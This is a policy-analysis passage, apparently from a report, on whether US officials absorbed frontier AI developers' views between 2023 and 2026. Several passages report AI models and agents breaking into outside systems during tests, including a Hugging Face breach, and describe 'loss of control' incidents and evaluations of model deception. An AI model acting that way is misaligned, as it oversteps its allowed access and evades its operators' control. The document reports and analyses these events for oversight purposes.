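Developers were already lobbying for different things in 2023. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described technology leaders who called for regulation while lobbying to make the rules work in their favour, and who disagreed about open models. The dispute became much more public in July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and after a Chinese company released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that performed at the frontier. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists the proposals that followed or preceded these shocks within a few weeks:

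| Date | Who | Proposal | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-funded body to test models before release, with voluntary reviews that could become binding | Between company-testing and licensing |
| 24 July | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Support for open-weight models as a source of American strength | Race |
| 27 July | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips, without a blanket ban on open models | Licensing |
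| 28 July | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Wide access to powerful AI, so that a few companies and governments do not control it | None of the three |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers | "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for international tools to slow development if AI begins to escape human control | Licensing, but going further |

Altman does not fit neatly into the table. OpenAI signed Huang's letter in favour of open models two days after Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about such models. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' petition, and he wanted governments, not companies, to decide whether to slow down. The petition came from employees, so it is evidence of what many people inside the companies think, not of what the companies will accept.

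Axios attributes the split to different views of the danger. Amodei and the supporters of the petition fear that powerful capabilities will spread faster than companies or governments can contain them. Huang and Zuckerberg fear that concentrated control will weaken America and give power to a small group of gatekeepers. Altman was trying to keep the advantages of openness while preparing for a slowdown, and had talked with the White House about building the tools a government would need to bring one about.

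Buiter's definition of cognitive capture assumes that the vested interest has one set of objectives and one perception of reality. By the end of July 2026, the AI industry had no agreed position on open models, binding tests or the pace of development. An official who sides with Anthropic on these questions disappoints Meta, and vice versa, so anyone who alleges capture must name the company or group of companies. The split also makes capture harder, because officials can hear well-funded experts attack each other's claims. The bluffing regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's model has no such help. But there may be some subjects that all the experts have reasons to avoid.

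It may therefore be more useful to look for capture in the views that developers share. None of the three executives whose plans Axios compared wanted a broad crackdown on AI, and all wanted rules to focus on a small class of the most powerful models. An official who had absorbed that outlook might never ask whether companies should be allowed to build such models, or might treat copyright, privacy and working conditions as minor. Critics such as Birhane and colleagues give those subjects much more weight. But shared beliefs are not necessarily self-serving, and developers may agree that frontier models need special attention because the models do need it.

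If an official's views changed at the same time as a company's, that would be stronger evidence of capture than agreement alone, but the cause would still be uncertain. An official who moved towards strict rules in the summer of 2026 may have been following Amodei, or she may have read about the break-ins and drawn her own conclusion.

### What each view implies about loss of control

Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot correct. The three views lead officials to treat this risk differently. The licensing view is most closely associated with it, but an official can support licences without taking the risk seriously. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also cite cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are dangers even if a model does exactly what its user asks. An official who wants licences only because of those dangers might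 approve a model that no criminal could misuse, without asking whether it could evade its operators.

People who hold the race view often consider loss of control unlikely, but some may think it likely and still believe that a Chinese company would build the same system anyway. That argument assumes that a system built in the United States would be easier to control, or at least that its builders would be more careful. Removing safety rules to win the race would make that assumption harder to defend. Zuckerberg's position rests on a different fear, that a few people will control AI too tightly. Wide access might reduce that danger while making it harder to recall a model that behaved badly.

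An official who holds the company-testing view would expect loss of control to appear in tests early enough for the company to respond. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence both for and against this view. The companies disclosed what their models had done, so the public learned about a serious problem. But the models had reached outside systems during the tests, so the tests had not contained the behaviour they were supposed to measure.

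## How much do officials depend on developers for what they know about frontier AI?

An official who wants to know whether a new model could evade its operators can read what the developer has published, question the developer's staff, or test the model. Unless the model is open-weight, all three require the developer's cooperation. This limits the evidence she can get, though it doesn't mean she has been captured.

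### Briefings and system cards

Much of the contact between officials and developers takes place in private, so researchers have had to interview people who see it. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In 13 of the interviews, experts identified advocacy as an important means of influence, including private meetings, informational events and dinners. According to a count the paper cites, industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One expert said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because a refusal looks like a snub. The same expert thought that an apparent consensus within the industry influenced governments most. The developers' public quarrels in 2026 have probably weakened that source of influence.

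Companies also bring knowledge to these meetings. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They mixed useful expertise with points that suited the company, and a listener needs a second source to separate the two.

The main public source on a closed model is usually its system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests, results and safeguards. The developer decides what goes into it. One expert interviewed observed that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, although the norm at the time was to release certain data. Others complained that companies would not reveal what was in their training data. Selective disclosure of this kind came up in nine interviews.

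A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). But developers still write these documents. A compulsory transparency report that gave two clean results but omitted the number of tests behind them would mislead an official as badly as a voluntary report with the same omission.

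### Who lets the testers in?

Government testers can rely less on what developers tell them by running their own tests, if the developer gives them the model. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and the agency later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

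The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, outlined the arrangements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. Testers with this access learn things that system cards leave out, which puts them in a position to contradict the company.

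The agreements have two weaknesses as a source of independent knowledge. CAISI is also the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, so its testers must keep up good relations with the companies that supply the models. NIST's announcement also contains no terms on what CAISI may publish or what happens if a developer objects to a finding.

By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish-language version of an Associated Press report. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent head, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings in deference to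 the industry. Other observers think closer ties to the president could bring the agency more money and prominence.

None of this establishes why publication stopped. Developers may have wanted the reports withheld, the administration may have wanted to avoid bad news, and the agency, which keeps losing staff, may have fallen behind. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. Until they get an answer, they have to rely on what developers publish, even though another part of the government has tested the same models.

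The terms of a newer scheme are also hard to examine. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text a month later.

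*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If the reports are right, UK AISI can test only what developers choose to give it, so its results are a selected sample, just as a developer's favourable tests are. A company may refuse because it fears what the testers would find, or because of a dispute unrelated to the model.

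Testers have a reason to be tactful, since a developer they offend may refuse them access to its next model. In McCarty's model, an agency has a similar reason to stay on good terms with a firm. But the refusals are also evidence against a cosy relationship, because a company would have little reason to withhold its models from testers it could rely on to approve them.

Funding does not guarantee access to models. CAISI receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The larger budget can pay for skilled testers and computers, but it does not give Britain the power to make an American company hand over a model. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which complicates the idea that the industry wants weak overseers. But a well-funded body that cannot compel companies to do anything might suit a developer better than a regulator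 would.

### What only the developers can measure

Even a tester with full access to a model learns little about how its developer uses it. One example is the share of the developer's AI research that AI systems now do. Officials need this figure to judge how fast models will improve and how much time they have to write rules, but the evidence is in the company's code, logs and staff records. The company also decides what counts as automated. The direction of any bias in its figure is hard to guess, since a high figure may impress investors while a low one may reassure governments.

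Developers likewise have the best information about how often users defeat a model's safeguards, what is in the training data, and what went wrong during training. Outsiders can sometimes detect a failure that reaches their own systems, as in the break-ins of 2026, but they will seldom detect one that the developer contained.

On 16 October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents, which they define as incidents in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The agencies ask developers to share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the National Security Agency. Developers must still meet existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents, but otherwise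 they decide whether to report, and they are the first to judge whether an action was significant.

A government can also obtain information by suing, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the July breach of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure is an allegation, but if it is accurate, an official who knew only of the few widely reported cases would have badly underestimated the problem.

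### Ideas that pass from companies into policy

Officials can also adopt a developer's concepts, which then shape the questions they ask. Experts identified this kind of agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. One possible example is the influential use of the term "frontier AI" in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, and one each with Microsoft and Cohere For AI. A ninth contributed while working as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mainly from universities and think tanks.

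"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. It argues that these models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the models can spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, possibly through licences, and argues that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough.

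In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues warned that because expertise is often found in private companies, there was a risk that "regulations informed by private-sector expertise will be biased towards pro-industry positions". They recommended institutions that could limit private influence, and said governments should get detailed advice from academics and civil society before adopting the proposals. They also acknowledged that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them. The warning about bias does not remove any conflict of interest, but it makes it harder to argue that they hid the danger from officials.

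The term has since entered law and official documents. California's statute is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and NIST uses the phrase "frontier AI developers". California's legislators departed from the paper by using revenue to identify large developers. Anderljung and colleagues had conceded that their own definition was too imprecise for regulation. The law's requirements are closer to industry practice, since several developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. In 2024 the former congressional staffer suspected that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, because compliance would cost them little and their competitors would have to catch up. But a legal duty also stops a company from abandoning its framework when it becomes inconvenient.

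The idea of uplift, meaning the help a model gives beyond what a person could already do without it, has spread in a similar way. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a model's capabilities count as dangerous only if they significantly increase risk in this sense, and noted that OpenAI had taken the same approach in GPT-4's system card. By October 2026 the concept was part of a government test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, partly to measure how much uplift a novice could get from a model.

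Measuring uplift makes sense because a model that repeats a library book adds little danger. But the measure can also favour developers. If officials compare each new model with everything already available, including rival models, each may seem to add little even though all of them together have made a weapon much easier to build. An official who adopts the concept without noticing this choice of baseline has taken on part of the industry's view, perhaps without anyone intending it.

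Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. So a test that a private company helped to build can still produce evidence unfavourable to developers.

Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence. In October 2026, federal agencies wrote "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because the president prefers that term.

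### Does AI meet Kwak's conditions?

Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most under five conditions. AI clearly meets some of them, but others hold only in parts of government.

*Officials resemble the industry's representatives.* Evaluators at CAISI and UK AISI need much the same technical training as developers' staff, and some people move between the two. Legislators have less in common with engineers. None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought bank regulators had with finance. The experts said appeals to a shared identity worked mainly along party lines.

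Developers can appeal to several social purposes that officials can share. Anderljung and colleagues open their paper with the prospect of cheaper medical and legal services, other people in the industry stress national strength, and some present their work as a way to prevent catastrophe. But officials can instead identify with the purpose of protecting people from AI. In a British survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of respondents said they needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with the technology.

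*The industry has high status.* Status came up as a means of influence in seven of the 17 interviews. One expert thought elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another described executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and praised "the builders" as the only people who understood the technology. The break-ins and lawsuits of 2026 may have damaged the industry's status, as the crash damaged the status of finance, but the interviews took place too early to show it.

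*Officials and industry staff have many social connections.* The evidence is mostly anecdotal. One interviewee described an executive whose many relationships gave his company a larger voice in policy debates. Such anecdotes do not show that officials and developers are as closely connected as oil inspectors in Lake Charles were with the companies they inspected. But the field is small, and one civil society leader thought few credible AI policy leaders were independent of the industry.

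*The issues are complex, and it is unclear who gains.* AI issues are certainly complex. The former staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. But officials can now more easily learn which company a rule would help, because Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia publicly attack one another's proposals.

If Kwak is right, government testers should be more exposed to cultural influence than legislators, because they resemble the developers' staff more closely and probably meet them more often. But testers can also check developers' claims, so they have less need to take them on trust than legislators, who have fewer ways to check them.

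### What the interviews leave out

Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors. Only one mentioned information overload, the flood of submissions that Wagner described.

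The sample limits these findings. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees by expertise and convenience, and excluded current employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. The group included one serving and one former congressional staffer but nobody identified as agency staff. No interviewee reported that regulators identified with the industry, but this is weaker evidence because regulators and people who had worked beside them made up little of the sample. The researchers also showed interviewees a table of possible forms of influence, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before CAISI took that name and before the policy changes of the following two years.

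The experts also disagreed about the public interest, naming 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most mentioned preventing harm, but some also wanted innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty, so they could have disagreed about whether the same policy was a result of capture.

### What news articles can and cannot reveal

Birhane and colleagues looked for 27 patterns of industry tactics in 100 news articles. They drew 25 from a collection that experts had assembled on regulation and the framing of AI, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage of the events they were studying. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the expert collection and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Because experts chose the collection for its subject, it shows what capture might look like but not how common it is. Of the 75 Reuters articles, 11 contained none of the patterns.

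Two researchers separately labelled the patterns in each article. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles, agreed on at least one label for another 44, and had none in common on 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. Exact agreement is hard to reach with so many labels available, but the 35 complete mismatches show that the labelling depends heavily on judgment.

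The pattern closest to cognitive capture is "Government adopting industry framing", in which officials repeat the industry's positions or consider only those, and diminish others. It often appeared alongside arguments about competitiveness. Even this pattern covers what officials said, not how they came to believe it, and many of the other patterns, such as lobbying, cover only what companies do. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about how far these tactics succeeded, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* includes a similar caution about cause and effect.

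### Who supplies evidence in public comments?

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the written evidence that reaches US agencies. They collected 40 dockets (the official files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. After removing short, duplicate and unreadable submissions, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

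Businesses submitted 709 of these comments, more than any other group, but cited fewer sources than other organisations. The table gives the study's estimates for comments of the same typical length. The first column of figures is the estimate for businesses multiplied by each group's ratio.

| Commenter | Sources cited per comment | Ratio to business | Ratio for research articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
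| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 | 1.1 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.32 | 3.4 |
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 | about 8 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.6 |

A business comment cites less than half as many sources as one of equal length from a university or a civil society organisation. Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more often than others do, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 organisations, including universities and campaign groups, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

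This is good evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's theory, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical references. It is weaker evidence about dependence on developers. The business category includes companies that don't train frontier models. Comparing comments of equal length also removes one of the advantages that worried Wagner, the ability to write more. And a developer's most valuable information may never appear as a citation, because it consists of test results and internal records that only the developer has.

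Citations also don't show what officials did with the evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Industry also has other channels, such as lobbying and testimony, where it may rely less on published evidence. Leach analysed one such channel, Senate hearings.

### How independent are the independent experts?

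Officials can turn to outside evaluators such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their operators. But these groups also depend on developers for the access they need to study closed models in depth. In autumn 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with both, and with Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro, evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind.

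This is much better evidence than a system card, and OpenAI has promised public reports. The evaluators may still feel the same pressure as government testers, since they will want access to the next model. They also have a reason to resist it, because officials would stop listening to an evaluator that never found anything wrong. The best test of their independence is the criticism they publish, and a critical report on a company that continues to grant access is better evidence than assurances from the evaluator or the company.

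Academics can study public models without a developer's permission, but many need its computers or money. Interviewees in ten of Wei and colleagues' interviews identified influence over academics as a channel of industry influence. A company need not change anyone's mind, because, as the former staffer pointed out, it can support researchers who already share its views, for example through advisory posts or endowed professorships. Each of these researchers may be honest, but an official who hears mainly from them gets a selected sample of expert opinion.

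Journalists may also favour industry sources. In one analysis that Birhane and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of the quotations in New York Times coverage of AI came from representatives of technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society.

Some groups outside the AI industry are also rich and well informed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the interests that AI threatens and that might try to influence a regulator. The paper presents their influence as a danger, but officials could use these groups to check what developers tell them. A hospital or a law firm can report how well a model performs in its own work but not what happened during training, so its knowledge is least useful on loss of control, where officials depend on developers most.

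The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting important AI outputs wholly on "institutional faith". The same standard applies to what officials hear about the models. If METR publishes a result that nobody else can reproduce, an official who accepts it is trusting METR instead of the developer. That is still an improvement, because METR does not sell the model, but the official should ask who decided what METR could see.

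## Have US policymakers taken over the developers' view of AI?

US officials depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier AI, so they have had ample opportunity to absorb the companies' outlook. The answers to the five diagnostic questions differ by year. In 2023 and 2024, Congress and the Biden administration took up ideas that developers had proposed. In 2025, the Trump administration wrote a policy that gave developers much of what they had requested. In 2026, leading developers asked for mandatory rules or a slower pace, and the president called warnings about AI a hoax.

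### 2023 and 2024: dinners, forums and promises

On 15 May 2023 Sam Altman had dinner with about 60 members of the House of Representatives. The hosts were Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican who later became Speaker. The next day Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licences. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

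The idea of licensing predates Altman's testimony. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2016. The witnesses' views on a new agency also did not divide industry from its critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, wanted one, as Altman did, while Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed one and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, warned that companies would outmaneuver a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

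That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for a bill. It included an independent licensing body, much as Altman had suggested, but would also have given people a right to sue AI companies for harm. Congress did not pass it.

In the same month Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a series of nine "AI Insight Forums", which were closed to the press and the public. At the first one, senators listened to Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, alongside union leaders and civil rights advocates, but could not question them directly. Hawley stayed away and compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies. One expert told Wei and colleagues that Schumer's top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first forum.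 This is good evidence that the companies had access to senators, but it doesn't show whether any senators changed their minds.

In 2024, Schumer's working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards. The figure came from an earlier commission on AI and national security chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The AI Now Institute and other groups responded in a "shadow report" that the senators had neglected the harms AI was already causing. Congress has done little to follow up on the recommendations, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

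It is hard to know whether this inaction disappointed the developers. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. A company may call for licensing knowing that it will probably not have to get a licence.

The White House acted faster than Congress. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to President Biden, and eight more joined in September. Their promises included letting outside experts test new models, protecting unreleased models from theft and publishing reports on what their models could do. The administration could not penalise companies that broke these promises, and the leading developers already did many of these things. An expert at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that announcements like these "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.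 Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful, and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

The executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model, and the results of its safety tests. Officials included the ability to evade human control through deception in their definition of a dangerous model. This requirement resembled the registration and reporting that Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for developers, had proposed three months earlier. But NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, dismissed the order as a wish list of red tape. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose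 AI. An official could therefore hear a developer support regulation while the developer's own trade association opposed it.

The five questions have mixed answers for this period. Experts outside the industry disagreed about licensing, so the belief behind it was contested. Officials had frequent, well-documented contact with developers, but they also heard from critics.

It is less certain whether the policies favoured the firms. The commitments placed little burden on them. Critics thought licences would keep out competitors, but two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted it. One said that developers had not yet made their products profitable, so protecting a market was not yet their goal. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

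Officials accepted the developers' commitments without a way to check them, which suggests they asked for little proof. But three months later they legally required the developers to share safety test results, which they would have had little reason to do if they fully trusted the developers.

Officials also made decisions that hurt the industry. The Commerce Department tightened limits on chip sales to China in October 2023, at Nvidia's expense. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, began an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). And in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, although restrictions would have suited developers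 of closed models.

Developers clearly influenced which proposals officials discussed in these two years. The evidence that officials had come to think like developers is much weaker.

### 2025: what the developers asked for

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump did so on his first day in office. His administration then invited comments on an AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. While the consultation was open, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He was therefore already wary of capture, at least the kind that produces strict rules.

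The table compares 12 requests from the developers' submissions of March 2025 with the plan that the White House published in July.

| Request | Who made it | What the administration did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Lighter environmental review and access to federal land | Met |
| Quicker government use of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Measures for civilian agencies and the military | Met |
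| A federal body to work with developers on national security testing | OpenAI, Anthropic | Gave the task to CAISI | Met |
| Promotion of American AI abroad | OpenAI | Export packages of chips, models and software for allies | Met |
| Support for open-weight models | Meta | Promised encouragement and better access to computing | Met |
| Official data on AI's economic effects | Anthropic | Told statistical agencies to study them | Met |
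| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding funds, but did not override the laws | Partly met |
| Tighter limits on chips for China | Anthropic | Promised better enforcement, but had just agreed to let Nvidia resume some sales | Partly met |
| A ban on risky Chinese models and equipment in allied countries | OpenAI | Told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, without a ban | Partly met |
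| Legal protection for training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Left copyright out of the plan | Not met |
| A target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Set no target | Not met |
| A revised version of Biden's "diffusion rule", which limited chip exports by country | OpenAI, Anthropic | Scrapped the rule in May | Not met |

The administration met six of the 12 requests in full and three in part, and refused or ignored three. OpenAI made eight of the requests and got four in full and two in part. Anthropic made seven and got four in full and one in part. The two companies did about equally well, although Anthropic's relations with the White House were much worse.

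The count depends on how one divides the submissions, and it treats a favourable paragraph on open-weight models as equal to lighter environmental review. It also leaves out what the administration added. A Republican administration did not need developers to ask it to build more power stations, and a government that wanted to beat China would probably have adopted several of the six without a consultation. The refusals are better evidence. Copyright may have been the request that mattered most to OpenAI, because authors and newspapers were suing it. On the day he launched the plan, Trump sympathised with the companies, saying that nobody could build a successful AI programme while paying for every article, but his officials did not put that view into the plan.

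The plan also included measures that OpenAI and Anthropic had not requested. The administration said it would buy models only from developers that kept their systems free of "ideological bias", and told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. These demands came from the Republican Party's quarrel with technology companies over free speech, and they created a compliance problem for every developer that sold to the government.

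### Did officials change their minds, or did Trump choose people who already agreed?

Whether policymakers took over the developers' view depends largely on what the people who wrote the plan thought before they took office. David Sacks was a venture capitalist when Trump chose him as his AI adviser. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had been an executive at Scale AI and had served in Trump's first administration. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. All three already knew when they took office that the industry disliked regulation.

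Dean Ball left a longer record than the others. He joined OSTP in April 2025, helped draft the Action Plan and left that August. The month he joined, he published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. At the time, he was a fellow at Fathom and the Mercatus Center and also had a post at the Foundation for American Innovation.

Ball proposed that the government should authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join the scheme would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return nobody could sue them in tort when a user misused their models. They would still be subject to civil rights and consumer protection law. Ball wanted the certifiers to compete so that society could find out which methods worked, and he included safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

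This would be a valuable bargain for developers, and many people would object to it. But Ball cited John Stuart Mill, Friedrich Hayek, James Buchanan and Robert Nozick on liberty and the limits of the state as the sources of his ideas. The paper starts from Hayek's distinction between setting rules for a process and pursuing a goal. Ball also said that researchers did not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and he thought regulating only how people use AI would not be enough. Someone who had simply absorbed the industry's talking points would be unlikely to emphasise either point.

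Ball's acknowledgements suggest otherwise. He thanked nearly 40 people, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and wrote that sometimes a single conversation had been "enough to strike fire". That describes well how relationships shape beliefs. But Ball had met people on most sides of the argument, and his list also includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and become one of its best-known critics, and Chris Painter of METR.

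If Ball was influenced, it happened before he entered government. The Action Plan also did not adopt his main idea, since it has no certification scheme and no protection from lawsuits. Kwak could still fairly ask why people with such views are considered for office while their opponents are not. Calling this pattern capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense would require evidence that the industry worked to get these people appointed and that the public was worse off as a result.

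### Nvidia's chips

In one case from 2025, officials changed their position after a meeting with an industry leader. In April the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the ban would push Chinese companies to build their own chips, and that America would do better to keep them dependent on its technology. He met Trump on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume sales, and officials including Sacks defended the decision with much the same argument. In December Trump allowed sales of a more powerful chip, the H200.

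The decision to allow Nvidia's chip sales looks more like capture than anything in the Action Plan. A contested argument reached officials through the company that would profit, and they reversed a costly decision. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the change to a trade agreement in which China resumed exports of rare earth magnets. Trump then demanded a 15 per cent share of the revenue from the sales, which someone committed to Nvidia's interests might not have done. If the policy changed in exchange for magnets and money, Trump's beliefs about chips may not have changed.

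Nvidia is also more a chip supplier than an AI developer, and Anthropic had asked for the opposite policy. So if the industry captured officials here, one part of it did so against the wishes of another.

On the other diagnostic questions, the signs of capture are stronger in 2025 than in the Biden years. The belief that regulation was holding AI back favoured nearly every firm, and officials seem to have applied a low standard of proof to it. In the plan, the White House told OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were hindering AI. It did not order a similar search for harms caused by a lack of regulation, so the evidence it gathered would tend to support deregulation. But this one-sidedness was part of what Trump had promised voters, and Carpenter and Moss are reluctant to see capture in deregulation that voters have approved.

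### 2026: developers ask for rules

The administration spent the first half of 2026 trying to stop states from regulating AI, as the industry wanted. A December 2025 order had created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. In March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

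The industry's evidence for overriding state AI laws was thin. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that the policy would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rested on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

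Some developers were already asking for federal rules. OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework with evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, and outside audits. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, found that these requirements depended on prerequisites that OpenAI had left unstated. Companies can safely support such requirements while nobody is yet able to apply them.

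OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 9 September OpenAI called for "mandatory national AI safety requirements". Later that month Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, although developers were split on whether to do so. Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

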